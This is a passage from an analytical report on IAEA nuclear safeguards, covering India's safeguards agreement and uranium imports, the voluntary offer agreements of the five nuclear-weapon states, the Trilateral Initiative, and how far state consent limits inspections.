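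India adds facilities to the annex by writing to the agency. Under paragraph 14(a), it offers a facility "on the basis of its sole determination", and safeguards apply from the day the agency receives the letter. The agency cannot add a facility that India has not offered. India also decided for itself when conditions were right to file the declaration of civilian facilities that started the process.

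India does not have complete discretion over where safeguards apply. Paragraph 11 also covers imported material and equipment if the supply contract requires safeguards, even if they are at a site India has not listed. As under the older rulebook, safeguards also follow nuclear material from a listed facility into an unlisted plant. India may move the material there only after the agency confirms that it has arranged safeguards at the plant.

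India makes the usual promise to use everything the agreement covers exclusively for peaceful purposes. Paragraph 5 also bars the agency from hindering India's use of materials and technology that India developed independently of the agreement "for its own purposes". The weapons programme fits this description, though the paragraph does not mention it.

#### Leaving the list

India can easily add a facility to the list, but under paragraph 32, safeguards on it end only after India and the agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity that matters for safeguards. India therefore cannot remove a working reactor just because its military needs have changed. Unlike the NPT, the agreement has no clause that allows withdrawal on notice. It lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to end it.

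Nuclear material can leave safeguards in the ways the older rulebook allows, such as return to the supplier or an approved swap for equivalent material. Under a separate rule, India may replace heavy water, which most of its reactors need, with the same amount of equal or better quality.

In 2018 a member of parliament asked how India "would come out of international safeguards in the national interest". The Department of Atomic Energy answered that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards on a facility. This is accurate only in a narrow sense, because the provision lets India remove a worn-out plant from safeguards. It is of little use to a government that wants a working plant for its weapons programme.

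#### The dispute over "corrective measures"

One sentence in the preamble seems to suggest the opposite. It notes that India may take "corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation of its civilian nuclear reactors" if foreign fuel supplies stop, but the agreement never defines these measures.

India wanted the sentence because of its experience at Tarapur. The United States had promised fuel for the reactors there, but in 1978 it passed a law requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and it stopped supplying India soon afterwards. Indian negotiators feared another cutoff, perhaps after another nuclear test, that would leave 14 reactors under permanent safeguards without fuel. The preamble therefore also calls reliable access to the world fuel market an "essential basis" of India's consent and refers to support for a strategic fuel reserve.

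Critics of the deal feared that India could cite the sentence to take reactors out of safeguards after a cut-off, and some Indian supporters welcomed it for the same reason. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, rejected this reading when the Board approved the text on 1 August 2008, saying that safeguards could end only as the agreement provided and that the preamble gave background.

ElBaradei had the stronger legal argument. A preamble helps to interpret a treaty but does not normally override its detailed rules, and paragraph 32 has no exception for an interrupted fuel supply. The only paragraph in the body of the agreement that deals with such a breach by a supplier, 52(c), requires India to report any disruption it causes at a listed facility. India could also take corrective measures that don't affect safeguards, such as drawing on its reserve, buying from another country or loading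 uranium from its own mines. Still, India got the sentence into an agreement that the Board approved. If India ever removed a reactor from safeguards, it could cite that sentence, and the Board would have to decide whether to find a violation.

### A protocol without extra access

India and the IAEA signed India's additional protocol on 15 May 2009 (Government of India, 2023), and it entered into force in July 2014.

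India's version of the Additional Protocol leaves out most of what the model text requires. It mainly requires reports on nuclear exports and eases practical matters such as inspectors' visas and communications. It does not grant "complementary access", the model's term for visits beyond routine inspections.

In other countries, such visits help inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material, but India may lawfully have any amount of it. An unknown enrichment plant in India would not in itself be evidence of a violation. The export reports can still help the agency trace equipment that reaches a country where a secret plant would be illegal.

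### How much uranium the imports release

The most serious objection to the deal was that importing uranium would free India's own uranium, which inspectors would never see, for use in weapons. This effect is called displacement. India cannot put the imported uranium into bombs because it stays under safeguards, but each tonne India imports for a safeguarded reactor is a tonne it need not supply from its own mines.

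Its possible size follows from the amount of fuel the reactors burn. The natural uranium that a reactor needs in a year, in tonnes, is

U = (P × 365 × L) ÷ (E × B)

P is the reactor's electrical capacity in megawatts, and L is the share of its maximum annual output that it produces. E is the share of its heat that becomes electricity, about 0.29 in Indian heavy-water reactors. B is the burn-up, the heat drawn from each tonne of fuel. In lecture slides, the physicist Rajaraman gives a normal burn-up of about 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne.

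The plan moved eight Indian-built reactors, with a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, to the civilian side. At 80 percent output, they needed about 265 tonnes of uranium a year. The eight reactors left outside, with 2,400 megawatts, needed about 360 tonnes. India therefore needed about 625 tonnes a year to run all 16 at that level, but its mines produced less than 300 tonnes a year in the mid-2000s. Because of the shortage, Indian reactors ran at only about half their capacity in 2008.

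Imports can thus release up to 265 tonnes of Indian uranium a year, if India would otherwise have fuelled the eight civilian reactors entirely from its own mines. To make weapon-grade plutonium, which is more than 90 percent plutonium-239, an operator removes the fuel early, at a burn-up of around 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Each tonne then yields about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium. At that rate, 265 tonnes would yield about 240 kilograms a year, 30 times the IAEA's threshold for one bomb.

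That is an upper limit, because India had less than 300 tonnes to share among all its reactors and could not have supplied the 265 tonnes without leaving the others short of fuel. If it had set aside 30 tonnes for CIRUS and Dhruva and divided the rest in proportion to need, the eight civilian reactors would have received about 115 tonnes. Imports in those years would have freed only those 115 tonnes, enough to make about 100 kilograms of plutonium.

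India seems to have used much of the released uranium to generate electricity. A report by the Indian parliament's Committee on Public Undertakings states that domestic uranium now fuels eight reactors with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, and that India imports the rest of its uranium. The eight unsafeguarded reactors have the same combined capacity, and Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022) reported that they use domestically mined uranium. In 2024–25 Indian reactors generated 56.7 billion kilowatt-hours, of which 39.2 billion came from imported fuel. Generating the other 17.5 billion would have taken about 375 tonnes of domestic uranium at normal burn-up.

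Whether India has surplus uranium depends on how much it mines, and published figures are poor. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, estimated output at about 600 tonnes in 2022. If that is right, about 225 tonnes a year are left after supplying the power reactors, and about 200 after also supplying Dhruva. The parliamentary committee, as quoted by News Arena India, implied much more. It wrote that domestic output meets about 30 percent of a future need of 5,400 tonnes of uranium oxide, which would be nearly 1,400 tonnes of uranium. CAPSS (2026), a defence research centre in New Delhi, treats the 30 percent as what the state mining company may supply in future, which is more plausible.

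India has imported far more uranium than it has used. It bought 18,843 tonnes for safeguarded reactors between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Imported fuel had generated about 342 billion kilowatt-hours by March 2025, according to yearly figures from the Department of Atomic Energy. Even if heavy-water reactors had generated all of it, they would have burned only some 7,300 tonnes. Part of the imported weight is oxygen, and new reactors need a first load of fuel, but India has probably stored enough for about a decade. The stock stays under safeguards, but it weakens the threat that suppliers were supposed to hold over India, because India would have years to respond to a cut-off.

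### Whether uranium limited India's arsenal

Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, made the best-known estimate of what the deal might allow. They put India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 500 kilograms, with CIRUS and Dhruva adding about 30 kilograms a year. With uranium freed up by imports, they argued, India could run one of its unsafeguarded power reactors at low burn-up and produce up to 200 kilograms more a year. They expected the prototype breeder, which the plan also left outside safeguards, to be able to produce about 130 kilograms a year in its blanket.

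The estimate of 200 kilograms is physically reasonable. Burning 265 tonnes of uranium to 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne releases about as much heat as one 220-megawatt power reactor in a year of continuous running. The difficulty is that the operator would have to replace the fuel nearly seven times as fast as usual, and the refuelling machines might not keep up.

Ashley Tellis, a strategist at the Carnegie Endowment who supported the deal, argued in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that the criticism rested on two false assumptions: that India wanted the largest arsenal it could build, and that only a shortage of uranium had held it back. India had about 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground. Tellis calculated that it would need roughly 21,000 to 30,000 tonnes to run its two weapons reactors and devote a quarter of the cores of its eight unsafeguarded power reactors to weapon-grade plutonium for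 the rest of their working lives. The power reactors would yield more than 12 tonnes of plutonium, enough for over 2,000 weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Report Addresses Critiques of U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006) attributed the fuel shortage of the time to short-term problems.

Tellis was right that uranium supply did not strictly limit how many bombs India could build. The Dhruva reactor produces about 100 megawatts of heat and needs only about 25 tonnes of uranium a year, less than a tenth of what India mined even during the shortage. A government determined to have more bombs could have supplied its weapons reactors first and accepted power shortages in its cities.

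But India could not use uranium it had not yet mined. Indian ore is low-grade, and the Department of Atomic Energy's *Uranium Imports* (2025) gives this as the reason domestic uranium costs more than imported uranium. Before the deal, when India's reactors were half idle, any uranium it irradiated for weapons was unavailable for electricity. Imports removed most of that trade-off. So Mian and colleagues could be right that the deal made a larger arsenal cheaper, even though India could have built one without it.

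Later estimates suggest that India's arsenal has grown, but much more slowly than the deal's critics thought possible. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put India's weapon-grade plutonium at around 700 kilograms in the early 2020s, about 200 kilograms more than the estimate from 2006, over fifteen years earlier. If India had made an extra 200 kilograms every year from 2010, it would have added about two tonnes by 2020. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads in January 2025.

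Production did not jump once uranium was plentiful, which supports Tellis's claim that uranium was not India's main constraint. The slow growth is weaker evidence for the claim about India's intentions, because India closed CIRUS in 2010 with no replacement ready, and a lack of production reactors could explain the pace as well as restraint could. The estimates are also limited as evidence about displacement, because outside experts calculate the stock mainly from the assumed operation of CIRUS and Dhruva. If India had made weapon-grade plutonium in an unsafeguarded power reactor, these experts could easily have missed it, and the IAEA has no right to check.

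Mian and colleagues also estimated that the breeder could make 130 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, more than five times as much as Dhruva does. That estimate has not been tested yet, because the reactor started up only in April 2026. The breeder would burn plutonium from the eight unsafeguarded reactors, and its blanket needs only a modest amount of uranium, so India could expand its arsenal this way even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it.

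## How nuclear-weapon states offer facilities for inspection

India accepted safeguards on reactors it had built itself in exchange for foreign uranium. The five nuclear-weapon states did not need such a deal, and the NPT does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement that lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian facilities. These agreements began as a concession to other industrial countries, which in 1967 did not want to be inspected when their American and British competitors would not be.

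### The offers of 1967

Japan and the members of the European Community that had no nuclear weapons raised the objection. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history with the treaty text, describes their worries that inspections might disrupt plant operations and that inspectors who toured the plants and read their records might give away trade secrets. Both risks would fall on a West German reactor builder but not on an American company selling to the same customers. Negotiators tried to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty but could not agree on a text. By late 1967 the dispute was a serious obstacle to getting the large industrial countries to join.

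On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson promised that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could also apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed how important the offers were to them, and both joined the treaty in the mid-1970s.

The American agreement entered into force in December 1980, more than ten years after the treaty did. The two countries had therefore joined the treaty on the basis of a promise, before the IAEA had inspected any American plants under the agreement.

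The other three nuclear-weapon states had different reasons. France signed its agreement in 1978 and China in 1988, although neither joined the NPT until 1992. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates China's offer to 1985, the year after China joined the IAEA. The preamble to the Soviet agreement, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), calls the offer "an act of good will" meant to encourage other states to join the treaty and to help develop safeguards. It does not mention commercial disadvantage, which mattered less to a country whose nuclear industry was state-owned.

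### From the list to the inspection

Under the American agreement, the process starts with a list of eligible facilities. The first list, from December 1980, had more than 200. The government alone decides which facilities to list, and the agency cannot challenge an omission.

The IAEA then chooses facilities from the list. The government cannot veto a choice, but the agency has to avoid treating competing American companies unequally. The agency can select a facility for either of two levels of safeguards. At the higher level, the facility receives routine inspections, as a plant in Japan would. At the lower level, the operator sends the agency its design information and accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors may check the design on site but make no routine inspections. A protocol from the 1970s, separate from the additional protocols of the 1990s, sets the rules for the lower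 level.

According to *International Safeguards* (2012), a guide from the NRC, which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, the operator of a selected plant fills in a long questionnaire about the plant's layout and the flow of material through it. The operator, the NRC and the IAEA then negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out where inspectors will measure, what they will seal and how often they will come. The agreement sets a target of about 90 days for this. Inspectors need not wait for the attachment, and in 1981 they began visiting the first selected plants while it was still being negotiated.

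Article 3 requires the agency to follow the same procedures it uses at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors normally announce visits in advance, and an NRC employee accompanies them at NRC-licensed plants. The government may conceal equipment or information it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to supply the necessary data another way.

#### How facilities and material leave

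A nuclear-weapon state can end safeguards far more easily than India or Japan can. Under Article 34, the United States can take a facility off the list by telling the agency the date of removal and how much nuclear material is inside. It normally gives this notice in advance, but need not in exceptional circumstances. Under Article 12, it can also withdraw only some of the material and leave the facility on the list. It needs no permission in either case and does not have to offer a replacement.

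If inspectors have sealed 100 kilograms of plutonium in an American vault and the government decides to use 40 kilograms in warheads, it notifies the agency, officials open the seals, and the 40 kilograms leave safeguards. This would violate the agreement only if the plutonium left without notice. Japan could not lawfully do this, and India could do it only by putting a matching quantity of plutonium under safeguards.

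The inspectors are therefore looking for secret withdrawals of nuclear material by a government that is free to withdraw it openly. The government seems to have little reason for secrecy, except to hide how fast it is building weapons. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that safeguarded material in the five states was still in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow.

The Soviet agreement, which now binds Russia, is looser still. Safeguards end on any material that Russia says it is withdrawing, and the text does not require advance notice. The American agreement lets the Board of Governors find the United States in "non-compliance", while the corresponding Soviet article covers only a finding that the agency cannot verify what has happened to the material. Under both agreements, the Board can report an uncorrected problem to the Security Council, where the government concerned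 has a veto.

Either government can also end its whole agreement on six months' notice, after consultations with the agency, without leaving the NPT.

### How the five offers differ

The five states' offers differ. The table shows what each makes available and which facilities were under safeguards in 2024, as the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace lists them from the IAEA's annual report. The last column covers complementary access, the short-notice visits that a full additional protocol allows.

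| State | Agreement in force | What the state offers | Under safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance | 1 storage facility | As in the model protocol, with a national security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | 1978, with a new agreement after Brexit | All civil facilities, with national security exceptions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
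| France | 1981 | Material that France designates, in facilities it chooses | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1985 | Some peaceful facilities, which the state names | 1 storage facility | None |
| China | 1989 | Civilian facilities that China lists | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |

The breadth of an offer has little effect on how many facilities the IAEA inspects. The United States offers the most facilities but has one under inspection. France offered 17 in 2024 and had three under inspection.

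A narrow list matters mainly because it limits the kinds of plant inspectors can enter. The Soviet Union offered "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors", so the IAEA could not have selected its enrichment or reprocessing plants unless the Soviet Union had decided to offer those too. According to IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety, France can even offer only part of a plant.

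French civilian plants nonetheless have a second set of inspectors, because the Euratom treaty makes the European Commission responsible for safeguarding civilian nuclear material throughout the European Union. *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France* (Calvez, Barriere and colleagues, 2023) counts nearly 180 "material balance areas" in France, zones small enough for an operator to measure everything that enters and leaves. The 17 facilities open to IAEA inspection contain 38 of these areas, or about a fifth of the total. Euratom's inspectors check that operators use civilian material for its declared purpose, according to the IAEA's text of the French agreement. This differs slightly from what the IAEA's inspectors check.

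Britain lost this second layer when it left the European Union, and its own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took over the work. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* explains that Britain sends the IAEA accounts and basic design information for every facility on offer, whether or not the agency has selected it. In 2025 these submissions totalled more than a thousand reports with about half a million lines of data, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. In the United States, only selected facilities send accounts. The IAEA can therefore track Britain's civilian nuclear industry through these records in a way it cannot track America's, although both governments made nearly the same promise in 1967.

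### The five additional protocols

Like India, each of the five nuclear-weapon states could choose how much of the model additional protocol to accept. Each may also lawfully keep nuclear material undeclared, so complementary access, which inspectors use to check for undeclared material, serves less purpose there than in Japan.

The United States accepted the whole Model Additional Protocol but added an exclusion for national security. American companies file the same kinds of report as Japanese ones, and government officials accompany inspectors on visits to check the reports. The United States signed the protocol in June 1998 but brought it into force only in January 2009, after the Senate and then Congress as a whole had approved the necessary measures. According to the NRC, the aim was to show other countries that accepting the protocol would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.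 Johnson gave much the same reason in 1967 for offering American facilities for inspection.

China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, in March 2002. Neither its protocol nor Russia's provides for complementary access, but the French and British protocols do, within limits. Hiroshima for Global Peace reviewed the position in 2016 and found that only the United States had ever hosted a complementary access visit.

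Export reports under all five protocols, like those under India's, can still help the agency in other countries. If China reports shipping reactor equipment that the buyer hasn't declared, the agency has a reason to question the buyer.

### What inspectors visit

The ten facilities in the table are less than one percent of the more than 1,300 places the IAEA checked worldwide in 2024. The nuclear-weapon states have more than half of the world's power reactors, but only one of the ten facilities is a power reactor, and it is in China. The others are enrichment plants, storage sites, and plants that separate or use plutonium.

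The selection changes slowly. The 11 facilities selected in 2016 matched those in 2024 by type and country, except that they also included a Chinese research reactor.

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each of the five states, but French and British bodies do for their own countries. Inspectors made ten visits in France in 2024, covering the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a factory at Marcoule that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. The visits took 61 person-days, or about three months of full-time work for one inspector, whereas inspectors are at Japan's Rokkasho plant almost permanently.

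British facilities receive more visits. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* records 37 IAEA inspections, and the number fell to 31 in 2025. In both years, they took place at four facilities on two sites. The IAEA's list for 2024 has three British facilities, probably because the two bodies divide the sites differently. France and Britain are inspected comparatively often, but their combined 47 visits in 2024 made up under two percent of the nearly 3,000 field verifications the agency carries out each year.

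The United States makes hundreds of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection, but very few are inspected. DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, written by a Pentagon programme that prepares American sites for foreign inspectors, counted 250 eligible facilities in 1998, of which 214 were licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 36 belonged to the Department of Energy. In June 2012 the NRC counted about 265 eligible facilities among its own licensees. Four of them sent nuclear material accounts to the IAEA, but the agency inspected none of the licensed facilities. The only American facility under inspection was the Department of Energy's K Area plutonium vault at Savannah River in South Carolina.

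In December 2020, the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* again reported that four licensees were sending accounts. It also reported that the IAEA had inspected 12 licensed facilities under the agreement since 1980, or about one in twenty of the more than 250 that had been on the list. The one American storage facility on the 2024 list is very probably the K Area vault.

Safeguards in these states also depend on where the material is. They cover it only while it is in a facility the IAEA has selected. Britain is dealing with this problem at Sellafield, in north-west England, where from 2028 a new plant will repackage civilian plutonium before the operator moves it to a modern store. To keep the present quantity of plutonium under safeguards, the government and the IAEA have agreed that the agency will select that store as well. Otherwise, the amount under inspection would fall as the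 operator moved the plutonium, without Britain breaking any rule.

### Why the agency selects so few

Governments decided that the IAEA should not inspect every facility the nuclear-weapon states offered. In 1970 and 1971, nearly 50 governments met in a Safeguards Committee in Vienna to work out what the new NPT safeguards agreements should contain. They realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. To inspect them all, the agency would have to double its safeguards budget and spend the extra money on countries that were allowed to have nuclear weapons.

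Australia proposed a compromise, which Italy, Japan and West Germany supported. The IAEA would fully inspect only American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, where an exemption would be worth most to a company. Other eligible plants would face lighter requirements, such as keeping records and sending reports. The IAEA feared that even this would overwhelm its staff with paperwork, so the American agreement let it decide how many plants should report. Four licensed facilities still sent accounts in 2020, which is what remains of the plan to put some burden on every American plant.

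The countries that had demanded equal treatment in 1967 therefore helped to limit it in 1971. Their complaint was about competition, and inspecting a few well-chosen plants addressed most of it at a price they were willing to pay.

According to DTIRP, the IAEA selected no American facilities for inspection between 1990 and 1993 because it was short of money. Inspections resumed in 1994, when the United States began to reimburse the cost.

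Cost is a weaker explanation now than it was in 1970. So many more facilities elsewhere are now under safeguards that adding 250 American ones to the present 1,300 would increase the total by only about a fifth. Many of the 250 would be ordinary power reactors, which are among the easier plants to inspect. Adding facilities in China, France and Russia would make the increase larger, but the agency's work would still not double.

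A better explanation is that inspectors would learn very little in nuclear-weapon states. At a Japanese reactor, they might detect the start of an illegal weapons programme. At an American reactor, they could only confirm that the government had not secretly taken civilian plutonium. The government already has tens of tonnes of military plutonium and could take the civilian material openly. The IAEA has a limited number of inspectors, so it has good reason to send them to Japan instead.

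### Whether the offers are more than symbolic

The offers were never meant to restrain a government's weapons programme, and they do not, since the government can end the inspections by sending a letter. The preamble to the American agreement says that their purpose "would thus differ necessarily" from that of safeguards in other states. It is fairer to judge the offers by whether they have delivered what their supporters expected: equal treatment for competing companies, practical experience for inspectors and some check on material from dismantled weapons.

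Equal treatment came closest to reality in the United States in the 1980s. The IAEA began by inspecting two commercial power reactors and a fuel factory in 1981, and about every two years until 1988 it moved on to two other reactors and another fuel factory. By the end of 1984, it had selected every American plant that made fuel for commercial power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting. Japanese and German fuel companies could not reasonably complain that their American competitors had escaped safeguards altogether. But when inspections resumed in 1994, they concentrated on surplus material from the weapons programme, and American commercial plants have had very little to do with the IAEA since.

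In Europe the offers still work roughly as Australia intended. Urenco enriches uranium at Capenhurst in Britain and at one plant each in Germany and the Netherlands. It competes with Orano, the French company that runs the Georges Besse plant, and the IAEA inspects all four plants. But Urenco also has an enrichment plant in New Mexico, which the IAEA did not inspect in 2024.

Even there, equality means only that some competing plants receive inspections. It doesn't cover the electricity companies that run reactors, the largest group of nuclear operators. The difference may not hurt them, because inspections take only some staff time and power companies in Japan and the United States do not sell electricity to the same customers. The competitive disadvantage feared in 1967 was always more realistic for companies that export fuel, enrichment services or equipment.

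The case for practical experience is stronger, at least for enrichment. An enrichment plant is hard to safeguard because the centrifuge halls hold a company's most valuable secrets and are also where an operator could rearrange the pipes to make weapon-grade uranium. In July 1983 the United States put a new centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, on its list, and the IAEA selected it the following month. For nearly two years, inspectors tried out unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, limited in number so that they would see no more than necessary. The Department of Energy then cancelled the plant for unrelated reasons, but inspectors later used the same type of visit in countries where secret enrichment would be illegal.

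This purpose is explicit in the Soviet agreement, which directs the agency to aim at "further development and improvement of safeguards techniques". Britain still contributes in this way. ONR, the British regulator, describes a centre of excellence for safeguards and non-proliferation at Capenhurst that it worked on with the IAEA and Urenco. Such work needs only a handful of suitable plants, so the short list seems more sensible for this purpose than as a way to make safeguards fairer.

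#### Surplus weapons material

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The agency began checking plutonium at Hanford in Washington State and highly enriched uranium at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. It later added uranium at Savannah River and uranium that the United States had removed from Kazakhstan in 1994 to keep it from anyone who might misuse it. In the early 2000s, inspectors visited four such sites every month.

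These inspections came nearer to the weapons programme than anything else under the five agreements, and they gave other governments independent evidence that the material existed and was in storage. The Y-12 uranium was under the same terms as fuel in a commercial reactor, so the United States could have taken it back for weapons by notifying the agency. American policy was against doing so, but a later president could have changed it. The agreement therefore doesn't support the State Department history's description of the policy as a demonstration that dismantling weapons was irreversible.

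Secrecy also put a practical limit on what the government could offer for inspection. Ordinary safeguards require inspectors to weigh and measure an item, but the shape, mass and composition of a plutonium component from a warhead are secret. The government could show the IAEA only material whose form no longer revealed anything about weapon design. Before offering the remaining components, it would have had to melt them down or chemically convert them, which takes many years.

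### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to solve both problems between 1996 and 2002 through a project known as the Trilateral Initiative. Russia proposed it a year after NPT members had agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had given up their chance to end the treaty, and in return they wanted progress on disarmament, which Article VI obliges members to pursue in good faith. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the goal was to let the two governments submit plutonium and uranium from weapons while it was still in classified form. The IAEA would then monitor the material indefinitely, and the governments could not take it back.

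To be useful, an inspection had to show that a container held weapons plutonium, but it also had to hide the weapon's design from the inspectors, most of whom come from countries without nuclear weapons. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make such weapons, so revealing the design would have been a legal problem as well as a breach of national secrecy.

The engineers worked on devices with an "information barrier". An operator puts a closed container into the device, where detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons it emits. A computer checks the readings against a few agreed criteria: whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether there is more than a certain amount. The readings stay inside the device, and the inspector sees only whether the container has passed. After that, the agency can use seals and cameras to follow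 the container as it would any other.

The inspectors and the host must both trust the measuring device. The inspectors must be sure that the host has not built it to pass every container, including an empty one, and the host must be sure that the device does not store or leak the readings. The more freely one side can examine the electronics before a measurement, the more the other worries about tampering, so they have to agree on who builds the device, who checks it and where it stays between visits.

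A conference abstract, *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), reports that the three parties held 98 joint events in six years and made substantial progress on the technology and the arrangements for inspection. The lawyers produced a Model Verification Agreement that would have bound the two governments separately from their voluntary offers. The most important difference from those offers was that a state could not withdraw the material for use in weapons again.

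Neither government used the technical framework. Both had lost interest by the time it was ready, and the project ended in 2002 without the IAEA verifying any classified material. This was the only serious attempt to turn the voluntary offers into a lasting limit on what a nuclear-weapon state could do with its own plutonium. It got as far as it did because one government proposed it and the other agreed, and the IAEA could not continue it without them.

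Shea and Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the agency, argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements with nuclear-weapon states, but Russia and the United States would have to want one. Their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that their dialogue on arms control had stagnated throughout the previous year.

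## What state consent lets inspectors see and conclude

The Trilateral Initiative stopped when Russia and the United States lost interest, and the IAEA could do nothing about it. This dependence on governments suggests an argument for why the agency has stayed within narrow bounds:

1. The IAEA's access to a country comes from its agreements with that country.
2. The agency cannot widen an agreement by itself.
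3. Governments refuse terms that would open their weapons to inspection.
4. Therefore, the agency's reach stops where governments choose.

The premises are all roughly true, but Iraq is a clear counterexample to the first, and the other two need qualifying.

### Access and agreement

The first premise has good legal support. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, confirms in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that the Statute's safeguards powers take effect in a country only through a specific agreement.

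In Iraq, the agency's powers came from the UN Security Council instead. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind a member state without its consent. The resolution required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons work, hand over any material usable in weapons, and let the IAEA inspect and destroy what remained. Inspectors went to undeclared sites, took away documents and demolished buildings, none of which Iraq's safeguards agreement allowed.

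Iraq could not choose where inspections stopped, which is the kind of consent the argument depends on. It did accept the resolution in writing, but as a condition of a ceasefire after losing a war. It had also long ago joined the UN, whose Charter gives the Council this power, but joining is too general a form of consent to count as choosing the limits of inspections.

Inspectors still needed Iraqi cooperation in practice. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days in a dispute over documents about the weapons programme. Inspections under the Council's resolutions stopped in December 1998 and did not resume until November 2002.

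The five nuclear-weapon states can agree in the UN Security Council to force such inspections on another country, but each can veto any attempt to force them on itself.

In North Korea, the agency had a right of access under an agreement but could not use it. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and North Korea refused. That March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

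The Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme and put off a full accounting of its past production. The special inspection never took place. North Korea had consented to the agency's legal powers when it signed its agreement, but inspectors still needed its officials to let them into the sites.

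A special inspection can work when a government wants one. In 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency to examine secret nuclear work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and inspectors did so.

A state that shuts inspectors out cannot stop the Board from reporting it. Carlson explains that the governments that drafted the comprehensive agreement around 1970 deliberately preserved the Board's power under the Statute to report breaches. They also let the Board report a state if the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has not diverted material to weapons. The Board does not have to prove that the state is making a bomb, which inspectors could rarely do. Carlson thinks the Board still needs enough evidence to show that diversion is more likely than not, and should first investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

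### What the agency can change by itself

The second premise is correct about the text of the agreements. The agency cannot add a facility to India's list or cancel the national security exclusion in the American agreement. But it has considerable freedom in how it uses the rights it already has.

After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's staff divided their proposals for stronger safeguards into two groups. They believed existing agreements already allowed the first group, which included taking dust samples where inspectors had access, and the agency began introducing these measures in 1995. The second group, which included visits to factories that hold no nuclear material, needed new legal authority and went into the additional protocol. About a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements have still not brought the protocol into force.

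A rule about new plants did not fit fully into either group. Under the original rule, a state had to send the agency a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the Board approved a stricter version, known as modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. The IAEA put the change into effect by exchanging letters with each state, so the Board's vote alone bound no state. Iran accepted the new rule and later stopped applying it. The IAEA says that this is contrary to Iran's obligations and has significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify Iran's programme.

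Persuasion has worked better with small quantities protocols. The agency could not change the original protocols without each state's agreement, so in 2020 the Director General wrote to the 31 states that still had one and urged them to amend or cancel it. By mid-2025 only 13 still had one, and the agency had put pressure on those states by no longer drawing yearly conclusions about them.

#### The dispute over the state-level concept

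The "state-level concept" drew the most serious accusation that the agency was expanding its role without consent. For decades, inspectors had planned their work largely plant by plant. Two states with the same kind of reactor could expect similar inspections of it, even if only one had a plant that could extract plutonium from the fuel. Under the state-level concept, the agency considers a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole and concentrates on the most plausible routes to a bomb.

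The agency had worked partly in this way since the early 1990s and had used the term since 2004. Resistance grew when it planned to apply the approach to more countries. Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had spent three months looking into states' questions and objections when he wrote *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012). In September 2012 member states asked the agency for a report on the concept. The Board discussed the report a year later, and Rockwood calls the reaction "decidedly vitriolic" in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She adds that some governments used the occasion to question existing measures to strengthen safeguards.

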